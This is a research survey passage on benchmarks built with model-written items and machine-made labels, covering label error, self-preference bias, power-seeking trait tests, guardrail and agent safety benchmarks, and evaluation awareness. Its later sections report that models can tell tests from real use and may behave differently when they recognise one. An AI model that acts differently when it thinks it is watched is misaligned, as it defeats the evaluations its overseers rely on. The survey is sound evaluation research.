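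Even after human validation, a model used to build a benchmark can affect its difficulty. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to write 6,000 Romanian minimal pairs and kept the 5,942 on which all the human judges agreed. Two large multilingual models scored 82 percent on hand-written pairs and 90 to 91 percent on the generated ones. Small models trained on at most 10 million words scored about the same on both, so the generated pairs weren't easier for every model. Claude's sentences may resemble the web text that the large models learned from, but Popa and colleagues did not test this.

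## Real texts with machine-made labels

A benchmark builder can avoid the oddities of generated sentences by using existing texts and having a model supply only the labels. This is the older sense of "silver", as in the CALBC corpus, whose builders ran automatic taggers over real research abstracts. The items are as realistic as their source, but the labels can be wrong.

Four recent benchmarks use language models as labellers. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) labels the claims in chatbot answers as correct or incorrect. A model wrote those answers, but they count as real texts here because the benchmark tests methods for spotting such models' mistakes. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) pairs findings from biomedical abstracts and labels whether they conflict. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) collects papers that introduce datasets and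 uses a model to fill in a 30-field form about each one, with fields such as the licence and known biases. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) labels which features, such as heated seats, a car advert mentions.

| Benchmark | Texts | Labeller | Part that people checked | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCH | 4,873 answers from four models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 200 answers | Conflicts with a person on about 7% of claims |
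| BioDivergence | 11,865 pairs of findings | Qwen2.5-7B, plus simple rules for some training pairs | None | Unknown; a rerun changed 30% of labels |
| CroissantMiner | 602 papers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 102 papers | 16.6% of human ratings found a fault |
| Auto-Features | 1,256 adverts | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 430 adverts | F1 of 70.2% against human labels |

### Dropping answers on which two labellers disagree

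Dentan and colleagues started with about 800 factual questions in four languages, each paired with a Wikipedia page that contains the answer. Four small open models answered each question twice, and a rule-based program split the 6,448 answers into 34,145 claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then labelled every claim, using the page's summary box and three short passages as evidence. The labelling cost about $50, and one person working at the speed of the team's annotators would have needed about 100 hours to do it.

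The team kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it. This rule removed 1,568 answers, and technical problems removed another seven. The finished benchmark contains 76 percent of the original answers but only 61 percent of the claims, because answers with more claims gave the models more chances to disagree. The dropped answers averaged 8.5 claims and the kept ones 4.3.

The two models probably agreed on most of the dropped claims. Their kappa was 0.753. If about 30 percent of claims are incorrect, as in the finished benchmark, they disagreed on roughly 10 percent of claims, or 3,500, but the filter removed 13,394. It also kept 84 percent of the answers from Gemma 3 and only 69 percent of those from Llama 3.1. Gemma made the most false claims of the four models, so the filter gave extra weight to the least reliable one.

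Before filtering, two annotators judged 511 claims from 100 random answers, with a kappa of 0.797. After filtering, they judged 865 claims from 200 of the remaining answers, with a kappa of 0.922. The samples are different, but the rise is too large to be due to chance. It shows that the remaining claims are easier to judge, but it doesn't show whether their labels are right.

Kappa between the automatic labels and those of the two annotators was 0.821 and 0.848. If we again assume that 30 percent of claims are incorrect, the automatic labels conflicted with an annotator on about 7 percent of claims, while the annotators conflicted with each other on about 3 percent. Dentan and colleagues describe the automatic labels as nearly as consistent with people as people are with each other, which is generous given that the automatic labels conflicted with an annotator about twice as often.

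Some of these conflicts probably come from differences in the evidence available. The annotators could consult any Wikipedia page, but the models received only extracts from one, with instructions to label unverifiable claims incorrect. If a claim is true but the extracts omit the supporting passage, both models will tend to give it the same wrong label, and a filter based on disagreement between the models can't catch the error.

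### A labeller that disagrees with itself

BioDivergence is a benchmark about why two findings seem to conflict. In the paper's main example, a threshold for antibiotic resistance works in Greek intensive care units but misclassifies many bacteria in a Thai study. Both findings may be right, because the places and strains differ. Its term for this is a contextual contradiction, as opposed to a direct one.

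In a pilot, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 labelled 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues switched to the 7-billion-parameter version for the release because it was faster and cheaper. They had not kept the larger model's individual answers in the project's files, so they could compare only the two models' totals, which came from different pairs. The 72B model labelled 62 pairs as having no conflict and 37 as contextual contradictions, while the 7B model labelled 55 as having no conflict and 43 as contextual contradictions.

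The models differed more on the explanations than on these totals. The 72B model gave a main reason for the difference, such as the patient group, in 35 of its 100 pairs. The 7B model gave one in all 100 pairs, including the 55 it marked as having no conflict.

The audit also compared the 7B model's new labels with its original labels for the same pairs in the release. The two sets matched on 70 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.456. These figures measure only how consistently the model labels the same pairs, and no person checked either set.

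Inconsistency alone limits how well any model can score. Suppose there are two possible labels and the labeller gives its usual verdict on each pair with probability p. Two runs then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

which gives p = 0.82. A model that always predicted the labeller's usual verdict would score about 82 percent, and less if some pairs are much less stable than others. With only 100 pairs in the audit, the ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 88 percent. (The released records leave out the abstracts, so the rerun may have had less to go on than the original labelling, in which case the true ceiling is higher.)

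The team's own trained model agreed with 69.3 percent of the test labels, with a kappa of 0.276. This kappa is well below the maximum of 1 but closer to 0.456, the labeller's agreement with itself. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the trained model's errors.

A second audit used Llama 3.1 8B, which was given the findings without the abstracts. Its labels matched Qwen's release labels on 64 percent of about 1,000 pairs, with a kappa of 0.20. The two models differed most on rare labels, with Llama labelling 66 pairs as direct contradictions and Qwen labelling one.

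Real texts bring another risk, because one abstract can supply many pairs and so appear in both the training and test sets. In an earlier version of BioDivergence, 94 percent of test pairs shared an abstract with the training set. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt the split so that no abstract appeared on both sides, and their trained model's F1 on contextual contradictions fell from 0.521 to 0.401. They attribute the drop to memorised abstracts, but the F1 of Mistral 7B, which they had not trained on either version, fell almost as much, from 0.502 to 0.389. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from a change in the test pairs, such as a smaller share of contextual contradictions. The new split is still better, but the drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

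### Comparing silver with gold field by field

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the labels in CroissantMiner by filling in a form for each of its 602 papers. The name comes from Croissant, a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets. Twenty-two annotators checked all 3,060 values for 102 of the papers against the source text, and at least three people rated each value. Of these ratings, 83.4 percent were "fully correct". The most common fault was an incomplete answer, and fewer than one in ten faults involved made-up information.

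Nobody reviewed the values for the other 500 papers, which form the silver set. Arda and colleagues write that silver "cannot replace gold for evaluation". The silver error rate may be similar because the same model and prompt produced both sets of values, but it could differ because the team chose the gold papers by hand and the silver ones automatically.

The published comparison shows how often each field has a value:

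| Field | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Annotation platform | 34% | 34% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| Language | 81% | 93% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| How to cite the dataset | 99% | 61% |
| Whether the dataset is still being updated | 100% | 8% |
| Average of all 30 fields | 72% | 62% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.84 across the 30 fields, so the fields that are usually full in one set are usually full in the other. The correlation does not measure whether the values are correct.

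The last field differs because annotators had to answer it for every paper, while the model answered only if the text mentioned updates. Without this field, the average gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. The remaining gap could arise because the silver papers document less or because the model missed things that annotators would have added. Comparing Claude's original values for the gold papers with the corrected ones would separate these explanations, since the papers would be the same.

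### Scores that measure agreement with the labeller

When a model supplies the labels, a score measures how often the tested model agrees with it. With two possible labels, the rate of agreement is

agreement = 1 − m − l + 2s

where m is the share of items the tested model gets wrong, l is the share the labeller gets wrong, and s is the share they both get wrong. The label noise formula for SEAHateCheck is the special case in which the errors are independent. If they are not, the worse model can come out ahead. In this invented example, the labeller is wrong on 10 percent of items:

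| | Errors | Errors shared with the labeller | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 1.2% | 88% | 80.4% |
| Model B | 15% | 6% | 85% | 87% |

Model B makes more mistakes but repeats more of the labeller's, and each shared mistake earns it a point.

CroissantMiner shows that a similar bias can survive human review. On the gold test papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.861 and the best other system 0.709. To find out why, Arda and colleagues had annotators review ten papers again, this time starting from values that GPT-5.4 had filled in:

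| Score on the same ten papers | Gold that began with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gold that began with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.608 | 0.678 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |

Each starting model gained 19 to 26 points. The annotators probably accepted any defensible answer they saw, and many fields have more than one. For example, they could not agree whether the "publisher" was the website that hosts the dataset, the conference or the creators' employer. A system whose answer is defensible but different from the starting model's then loses points.

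Some related models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini, gained a smaller advantage from their own family's gold. But when the two starting models are excluded, the rankings under the two versions correlated at 0.90. The team therefore leaves Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of its ranking and advises some care when comparing families.

Auto-Features has the problem in its main test sets, where Gemini supplied about 65 percent of the labels. Each advert comes with the manufacturer's list of roughly 150 possible features. Older Gemini models first marked the phrases that mention features. Students then added phrases they had missed and split any that wrongly joined two features. The students also linked each phrase to the list for the gold adverts, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did the linking for the silver ones.

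Before using Gemini alone, Ventirozos and colleagues compared its links with people's on 1,301 phrases and found a kappa of 0.682. Two people had a kappa of 0.641 with each other, but on a separate and much smaller sample. The team therefore claims only that Gemini is as reliable as one more annotator, which is a modest standard given that level of human agreement.

To measure the effect of the labels, the team trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, only on adverts with Gemini's labels and tested it against both kinds:

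| Labels under test | Labels used for scoring | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Human | 70.2% |
| The trained model's | Human | 55.2% |
| The trained model's | Gemini's | 68.4% |

Gemini's 70.2 percent is not directly comparable with the trained model's 55.2, because Gemini only had to link phrases that people had already corrected, while the trained model also had to find the phrases itself.

The trained model scored 13 points higher against Gemini's labels than against people's. The two tests used different adverts, but differences in how often the features appeared account for only about one point of the gap. If F1 scores could simply be averaged, the model would score about 64 percent on a test with 65 percent Gemini labels, nearly 9 points more than on human labels alone.

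The higher score may be at least as accurate as the lower one. Ventirozos and colleagues examined 60 disagreements between the trained model and the human labels and attributed about a third to annotator mistakes. In one, the model correctly linked the word "Immobiliser" in an advert to that feature, but the annotators had not. If those 60 are typical, removing the annotators' mistakes would raise the model's F1 to about 65 percent or more and close most of the gap.

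The results of other checks of Gemini's labels also depend on what counts as an error. Against the human labels, Gemini's precision was 77 percent and its recall 64 percent. When Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed 1,445 of its links, they rejected only 1.5 and 2.3 percent, respectively. They were told to reject a link only if they were confident it was wrong, and they did not look for missing links. Missing links are especially harmful in a test set because a model that finds the feature loses a point.

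MUCH is less exposed to this kind of bias. The methods it tests mostly use the probabilities a small model assigned to its own words, so they are unlikely to share GPT-4o's mistakes about Wikipedia.

### What each silver set can support

The silver parts of Auto-Features and CroissantMiner are suitable for training because human-checked texts are available for testing the trained models. In Auto-Features, the model trained only on silver labels did worst on features that were rare or absent in its training data. MUCH could also be used to train a detector of false claims, with its 200 human-labelled answers set aside for testing.

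BioDivergence is a poor choice for training because a model would learn an inconsistent labeller's labels, mixed with labels from simple rules. When Hossain and colleagues merged duplicate pairs, 591 of 635 had conflicting labels. They recommend using the labels only for evaluation, but labels that no human has checked are no safer for that purpose.

CroissantMiner's silver set can show which kinds of information dataset papers usually omit, but not how often they omit it. By its machine-made labels, about half of papers discuss biases, compared with 74 percent of the human-checked papers. Changes over time would be more reliable if the model missed about the same share of the information every year.

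The other sets are less suitable. MUCH's filter removed long answers disproportionately, so the share of false claims in the set doesn't measure how often the models make them. BioDivergence can't show how often studies contradict each other, because one labeller found 66 times as many direct contradictions as another. Auto-Features could show which features sellers mention most, but the links Gemini missed would make the counts too low.

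MUCH can rank methods whose scores clearly differ. Its main measure is the chance that a method rates a random false claim as less certain than a random true one. The best method, CCP, scored 0.772 and the next, SAR, scored 0.746, while the three simplest were within 0.005 of each other. Random label errors would shrink these gaps but usually wouldn't change the order. However, differences as small as 0.005 are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

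For the other three, a ranking should be based on human labels. CroissantMiner already ranks models this way. On its silver set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score nearly 100 percent by repeating its own answers. In Auto-Features, the trained Qwen model beat DeBERTa, an older type of model, by 63.9 to 59.0 percent on the mixed labels. Scoring both on only the human-labelled adverts would show whether the lead depends on Gemini's labels. BioDivergence has only 842 test pairs, so three experts could turn its test set into gold by each labelling every pair, a total of 2,526 judgements.

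## Safety tests written by models: the same trait, different scores

Nearly every item so far has had a right answer, even if people argued about it. Safety researchers also test models for traits, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The builder of a trait test decides which answer shows the trait, and the score is the share of questions on which the model chooses that answer. Nobody knows the true score in advance, so the effect of flawed questions can be mistaken for a trait of the model.

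### The first large collection

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had language models write 154 datasets, most of them about traits, because writing tests by hand was slow and expensive. A model wrote candidate questions from a description of the trait, sometimes with a few examples. A model also judged which answer showed the trait, and the team used these judgements to filter out doubtful candidates. Crowd workers read samples and agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels, depending on the dataset.

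For 16 traits related to risks from advanced AI, the collection also includes questions written by people. Each of these traits has 1,000 generated questions and roughly 500 human-written ones, for a total of 24,500 across the 16 traits. One question about power-seeking is whether the model ever expects to check its own code without humans double-checking it. The answer "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as power-seeking.

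The crowd workers' approval shows that readers could usually tell which answer displayed the trait, but two sets of approved questions could still give the same model different scores.

### Two tests of one trait

In 2024, researchers gave both versions of the 16 tests to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Scores on the two versions differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the generated ones. With that many questions, chance variation in which ones each set included would explain a difference of only about 4 points.

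The answer key might explain much more, because the researchers found that it was completely reversed for some traits, including power-seeking. They don't specify which version had the fault, or whether they corrected it before calculating Haiku's scores. If one of the two keys was still reversed at that point, Haiku's real scores were either 25 and 12 percent or 75 and 88 percent, and the gap was 13 points instead of 63. Correcting power-seeking alone would lower Haiku's average gap only from 23 to about 20 points, so the two versions would still disagree.

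They also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the trait:

| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Answer choices | Two to eight | Two |
| Layout | Consistent | Varied, with several styles of heading |
| Last line | Always "Answer:" | Never "Answer:" |
| Average quality rating out of 10 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

The number of choices matters because a model that picks at random will show the trait half the time if one of two choices shows it, but only one time in eight if one of eight does. Some generated questions also contained hints about which answer to pick, and some appeared more than ten times.

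When the researchers had newer models write fresh questions from the original definitions and examples, the gap shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only after they extracted the common topics of the human-written questions and asked for more questions on those topics. Subject matter therefore probably explains part of the original gap. A question about becoming president and a question about working without supervision both test for power-seeking, but a model may accept one kind of power and decline the other.

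The researchers left those topics out of their final datasets because they didn't regard the human-written questions as a gold standard. They had found convoluted questions and wrong labels in the collection, and the generated version got higher quality ratings in the table. But GPT-4o mini gave those ratings, and a model may prefer machine-written text.

In a more useful check, which the researchers call limit testing, they asked GPT-4o mini to answer each question first with as much of the trait as possible and then with as little. If the answer stays the same, the question can't measure the trait, at least in that model. Some self-awareness questions failed because the alternative answer required the model to claim to love spicy food, which it wouldn't do even when asked. Limit testing should also expose an inverted answer key, since the model would then score lower when told to show the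 trait than when told to hide it.

### Why trait tests are more exposed

If a builder accidentally inverts the answer key of a yes/no reading test, a model that answers 90 percent of the questions correctly will score 10 percent, and the mistake will be obvious. The same mistake in a power-seeking test will give a model that chooses power 12 percent of the time a score of 88 percent, making it look dangerous.

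Changes in wording are harder to spot. If "yes" shows the trait in 80 percent of one set's questions and 40 percent of another's, a model that always says "yes" will score 80 and 40 percent without having any consistent preference about power. In a reading test, someone could compare the answers with the passages and see that the model wasn't reading them.

Language models have such habits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and paraphrased prompts gave the same model nearly opposite personality profiles. It also cites a study in which models shifted their answers towards socially desirable traits by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they were given more questions.

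One way to check a test is to reword its questions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) used GPT-4 to expand 71 items from human personality tests into a much larger set, and counts how often a model's answer changes when GPT-3.5 paraphrases the question. But a model can answer consistently and still behave differently from its answers in practice, so *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in real tasks. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), test builders often don't even check whether generated items cover the trait.

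### BabelSafe: a written rule for every item

A builder can avoid some of these problems by tying each item to a written rule, so that people can check its label. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for guardrails, models that classify text as safe or unsafe. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines covering 13 language settings, and models then wrote about 51,000 requests and responses that break or respect those rules. For example, asking how to break into a house violates a rule against instructions for illegal activities, while asking about the legal consequences of a break-in does not.

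Five models from different companies then judged whether each item broke its rule, and an item stayed only if at least four of them agreed. This is stricter than a majority vote but looser than the unanimity that ParallelPARC required.

To check the labels, Zhao and colleagues sampled 20 items of each of four types in each language and had ten native speakers judge each item. These 1,040 items make up 2 percent of the benchmark, and the rest are silver.

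| Type of item | Human judgements that matched the label |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
| Requests in a realistic professional setting | 82.8% |
| Requests with text added to mislead the guardrail | 82.8% |
| Responses | 72.6% |
| Average | 81.6% |

If the five models made independent mistakes and were each right 90 percent of the time, only about 0.05 percent of the accepted labels would be wrong. But a majority of the ten human annotators supported the label for only 82.7 percent of the 260 responses, counting ties as disagreement. About 45 responses therefore had labels without majority support.

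The disagreement seems to have been concentrated on particular responses, so careless annotators can't fully explain it. If each annotator had a 72.6 percent chance of matching the label on every response, a majority of the ten would have supported about 89 percent of the labels, but the actual figure was lower.

It is less clear who was right about the 45 disputed responses. They are deliberately borderline, and the instructions told annotators that they needed no expertise, although the rules come from legal documents. The five models may have read the rules more carefully, or they may have all made the same mistake, as BLiMP's validators did. Zhao and colleagues recruited legal professionals, who gave the extracted rules an average of 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source. Asking them to judge the disputed responses too would help settle the question.

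The best guardrail caught only 49 percent of the responses labelled unsafe, with almost no false alarms. Unsupported labels could explain a large part of this apparent failure, but not all of it. If half of the responses are labelled unsafe and, in the worst case, all of the unsupported labels are among them, a guardrail that agreed with the annotators would still catch about 65 percent of the responses labelled unsafe.

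That guardrail was the team's own BabelGuard, which they had trained on other BabelSafe items. On the simple requests, its F1 was 12 points higher than the nearest outside model's, compared with an average lead of 5 points across six older benchmarks. Part of its advantage on BabelSafe may come from having learned how the five models label items.

### Agent-SafetyBench: revising every case

Tests for AI agents are harder to generate because each case needs tools, data and a plausible way for the agent to fail. In one case from *AGENT-SAFETYBENCH* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the current infection rate. One tool returns 50 percent, and another would show that this figure is false. The agent fails if it passes on the figure without checking it.

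Zhang and colleagues adapted 876 of the benchmark's 2,000 cases from existing material and had GPT-4o generate the other 1,124. GPT-4o's first cases covered few topics, and many gave an agent no clear opportunity to do anything unsafe. The team got better results by assigning each case one of 300 new settings and having GPT-4o describe an agent's likely risky actions along with each case.

Even then, "a large proportion" of the generated cases needed substantial revision. Crowd workers could not do this reliably, despite detailed guidelines and extensive feedback, so at least one researcher reviewed and revised every case. The researchers then ran all 2,000 cases on two models, labelled the 4,000 resulting records by hand and corrected any further faults they found. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) also had problems with crowd workers, and replaced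 their ratings with its authors' own when it needed reliable labels.

The finished cases are gold even though a model drafted more than half of them. A second researcher from the team checked 200 at random and found 98 percent reasonable. Researchers who helped design the benchmark may be more lenient than outsiders, and making sense is an easier standard to meet than BabelSafe's agreement on a label. But the human revision probably made a real difference. GPT-4o did not do noticeably better on the cases it had drafted, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the revision.

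None of the 16 agents tested behaved safely in more than 60 percent of cases. A trained model judged the cases. It agreed with human labels on 91.5 percent of 200 records, compared with 75.5 percent for GPT-4o. By the label-noise formula used for SEAHateCheck, an agent that is safe 60 percent of the time would score 58 percent, and one that is safe 20 percent of the time would score 25 percent. The scores therefore slightly understate the differences between agents, but scoring errors do not explain the generally poor results.

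### How realistic are generated scenarios?

Human revision can make a case valid without making it realistic. Some of Agent-SafetyBench's settings involve tools that do not exist, such as one for cloning minds. Zhang and colleagues included these settings to cover risks that might emerge later.

Simulated people can be unrealistic too. *VERA-MH* (2026) uses a language model to play the user in tests of how chatbots handle conversations about mental health. In early versions, these users wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs per message and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told the model to match each character's style and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful, after which many simulated users left in apparent frustration. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) similarly found that, with plain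 prompting, the generated speakers almost never contradicted themselves or failed to cooperate, whereas real people often do.

Some benchmark builders ask people to rate realism directly. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests how models behave under pressure, had five people rate each of 100 scenarios. Edge cases scored lower for plausibility, although they are essential to such a test. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators rated 160 of 960 generated agent scenarios and agreed on 91.9 percent of the pass/fail decisions. The team chose the 160 by their order after filtering, not at random, so they may not represent the other 800.

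### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and its score would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether someone genuinely needed the answer, and averaged the replies into a score for how test-like the transcript seemed.

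The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families did best, so models released since may do better. The tests included hand-written ones, such as programming tasks from SWE-bench, so models recognise hand-written tests as well as generated ones.

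Part of this success may come from superficial differences. Chat-style transcripts made up 76 percent of the tests but only 56 percent of the real use, where coding sessions were more common. Labeling every chat a test and every coding session real would score 0.60.

Realism scores also depend on which model is in the transcript. Li and colleagues took real coding conversations involving six models and had each model judge them all. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and the identity of the model in the conversation accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores, even though all the conversations were real. A builder who compares test transcripts from one model with real transcripts from another may therefore be measuring the difference between the two models' styles.

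*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models recognise a test or just its format. The best of 37 open models scored 0.714 on chat transcripts, while people had scored 0.819 in an earlier study. When the prompts had a benchmark-like format that was equally compatible with a test and with real use, the best score fell to 0.622. A version of Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing, because it had been treating anything that looked like a benchmark question as a test.

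Models may internally represent the difference between test prompts and real ones even when their answers don't reveal it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate the two kinds of prompt, and the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six.

In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tries to separate the effect of a task from the effect of its surroundings. Researchers run test scenarios and tasks from real use through the same simulated environment, then ask a model which of two transcripts is more likely to be a test. If real tasks also look like tests to a model, they would in real use too, so the test scenarios may still predict its behaviour.

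### Does realistic wording change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues also added different statements to 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied:

| Statement added to the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| An academic framing | 18.1% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Compliance fell by about 5 points when the prompt announced a grader and by slightly more when it called the situation real. Wording clearly matters, but this is not the pattern one might expect if models behaved well only when they thought someone was testing them. In a separate experiment with one small model, outright refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 percent when a task was hypothetical instead of real. Ambiguous answers made up for nearly all of the drop, and compliance hardly changed.

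These experiments test the effect of telling a model that something is real, which is different from making a scenario realistic. The scoring method also affected the results. When another language model judged the responses, 21 of 140 differences were statistically significant, but only one was significant when the responses were scored by keyword search.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single score for recognising tests reliably indicates how safely a model will behave in use. Across models, only one of the 15 correlations between their measures was significant: models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less resistant to framing effects. To find out whether recognition distorts a safety score, a builder therefore has to measure the behaviour itself, for example by running matched versions of each scenario.

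### Starting from real conversations

Another way to make tests realistic is to use real conversations, as the benchmarks with machine-made labels used real texts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in the OpenAI article *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. OpenAI's *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* describes running a new model on a representative sample of past user conversations. This gives the test the same mix of situations as real use and removes most of the clues that it is a test.

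Replacing the last messages in a conversation may not remove every trace of the original model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with newly generated ones, and the original model's identity still affected how test-like the conversations seemed.

Representative samples also contain few examples of rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a builder needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of capturing it at least once, and then needs a reliable way to find it. A generated scenario can create the relevant situation every time, but it can't show how often that situation occurs in real use.

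## How to divide a fixed budget between gold and silver

Suppose a benchmark builder can afford 1,200 human judgements. They could cover 1,200 items with one annotator each, or 400 items with three. N items with K annotators each require N × K judgements, so on a fixed budget, more annotators per item means fewer items. The builder could also buy fewer human judgements and spend the rest on silver labels from a model.

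### More items or more annotators per item

Take annotators who choose between two labels, are right 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. Two models with true accuracies of 80 and 75 percent answer the same items, and exactly one of them is right on 15 percent of those items. By the label noise formula used for SEAHateCheck, they would score as follows:

| | 1,200 items, one annotator | 400 items, majority of three |
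|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10% | 2.8% |
| Score of the better model | 74.0 | 78.3 |
| Score of the worse model | 70.0 | 73.6 |
| Gap between them | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Margin of error for the gap | 2.2 | 3.8 |

One annotator per item is better for telling the models apart, because the gap is larger relative to its margin. This would hold even with less accurate annotators, because a majority of three can widen the gap by at most half, while having a third as many items widens the margin by about 73 percent. Three annotators are better for estimating a model's true accuracy, since 78.3 is much closer to 80 than 74.0 is. They also help find faulty items, and make more sense when items are scarce or expensive to write.

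Real ratings show the same advantage for breadth. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

The choice is harder when people legitimately disagree. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated it for such tasks. Their simulator draws human answers from distributions fitted to real data, creates two models of which one is worse by a known amount, and checks whether a statistical test detects the difference. They varied K from 1 to 500 and the total number of judgements from 100 to 50,000. (Google's own summary, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, gives 100 to 50,000 as the number of items, but in the paper it is N × K.)

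The data included 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES), 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries (D3code), and 2,000 tweets about jobs. The best division depended mostly on the metric. Accuracy is how often a model gives the most common human answer. Total variation is the distance between a model's mix of answers and people's. If 60 percent of people call a comment toxic and 90 percent of the model's answers do, the distance is 0.3.

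The table shows the smallest budget that revealed the difference between the models, as items × annotators per item:

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 × 1 | 8 × 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 × 1 | 6 × 80 |
| D3code | 1,250 × 2 | 7 × 140 |
| Job tweets, question with 5 options | 250 × 1 | 6 × 40 |
| Job tweets, question with 12 options | 5 × 100 | 1 × 240 |

For accuracy, more items were nearly always better than more annotators per item. With a budget of 2,500 judgements on the toxicity data, the better model came out ahead in 86 percent of runs with one annotator per item, 65 percent with ten and 23 percent with 250. The last setup had only ten items, so many of the other runs were probably ties.

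Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 judgements can be enough if the builder divides them well. That advice suits a builder who wants to measure the spread of human opinion, but the table shows its limits. Eight comments may reveal a difference between two simulated models, but they can't represent the variety of toxic speech. The best number of annotators also depends on the statistical criterion. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation, it was between one and eight on these five datasets. They have not tested the recommendations on newly collected data.

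The choice also depends on annotators' habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated annotators who behave consistently across items, such as a rater who is always strict. For one error measure, this raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

### Precise but wrong

Now suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent and the builder has 400 gold labels without errors. The 95 percent margin of error is

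1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.039

or 3.9 points. With 20,000 silver labels it would be only about 0.6 points. But if 10 percent of the silver labels are wrong at random, the estimate centres on 74 percent, and the interval runs from 73.4 to 74.6. More silver labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

The typical error of an estimate from n gold labels is √(0.16 / n), which is 6 points when n is about 44. So about 44 gold labels would usually give an estimate as close to the truth as any number of these silver labels.

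### Correcting silver scores with gold labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two. The builder scores the model on the whole silver set, has people label a random subsample, and uses the subsample to measure how far the silver scores are off:

estimate = average silver score + average of (gold score − silver score) on the subsample

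Among 400 randomly chosen items, about 40 have a wrong silver label. The model answers 32 of these correctly but is marked wrong. On the other 8 it makes the same mistake as the label and is marked right. Scoring against silver labels therefore undercounts the model's correct answers by 24 out of 400, or 6 percentage points. Adding this to the measured accuracy of 74 percent gives the true accuracy of 80 percent.

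Both averages are uncertain, so the variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = σs² / N + σd² / n

Here N is the number of silver labels, n the number of gold labels, σs² the variance of the silver scores, and σd² the variance of the differences between gold and silver scores. In the example, σs² is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. Gold and silver scores differ on 10 percent of items, by 6 points on average, so σd² is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.096. The margin is then

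1.96 × √(0.192 / 20,000 + 0.096 / 400) = 0.031

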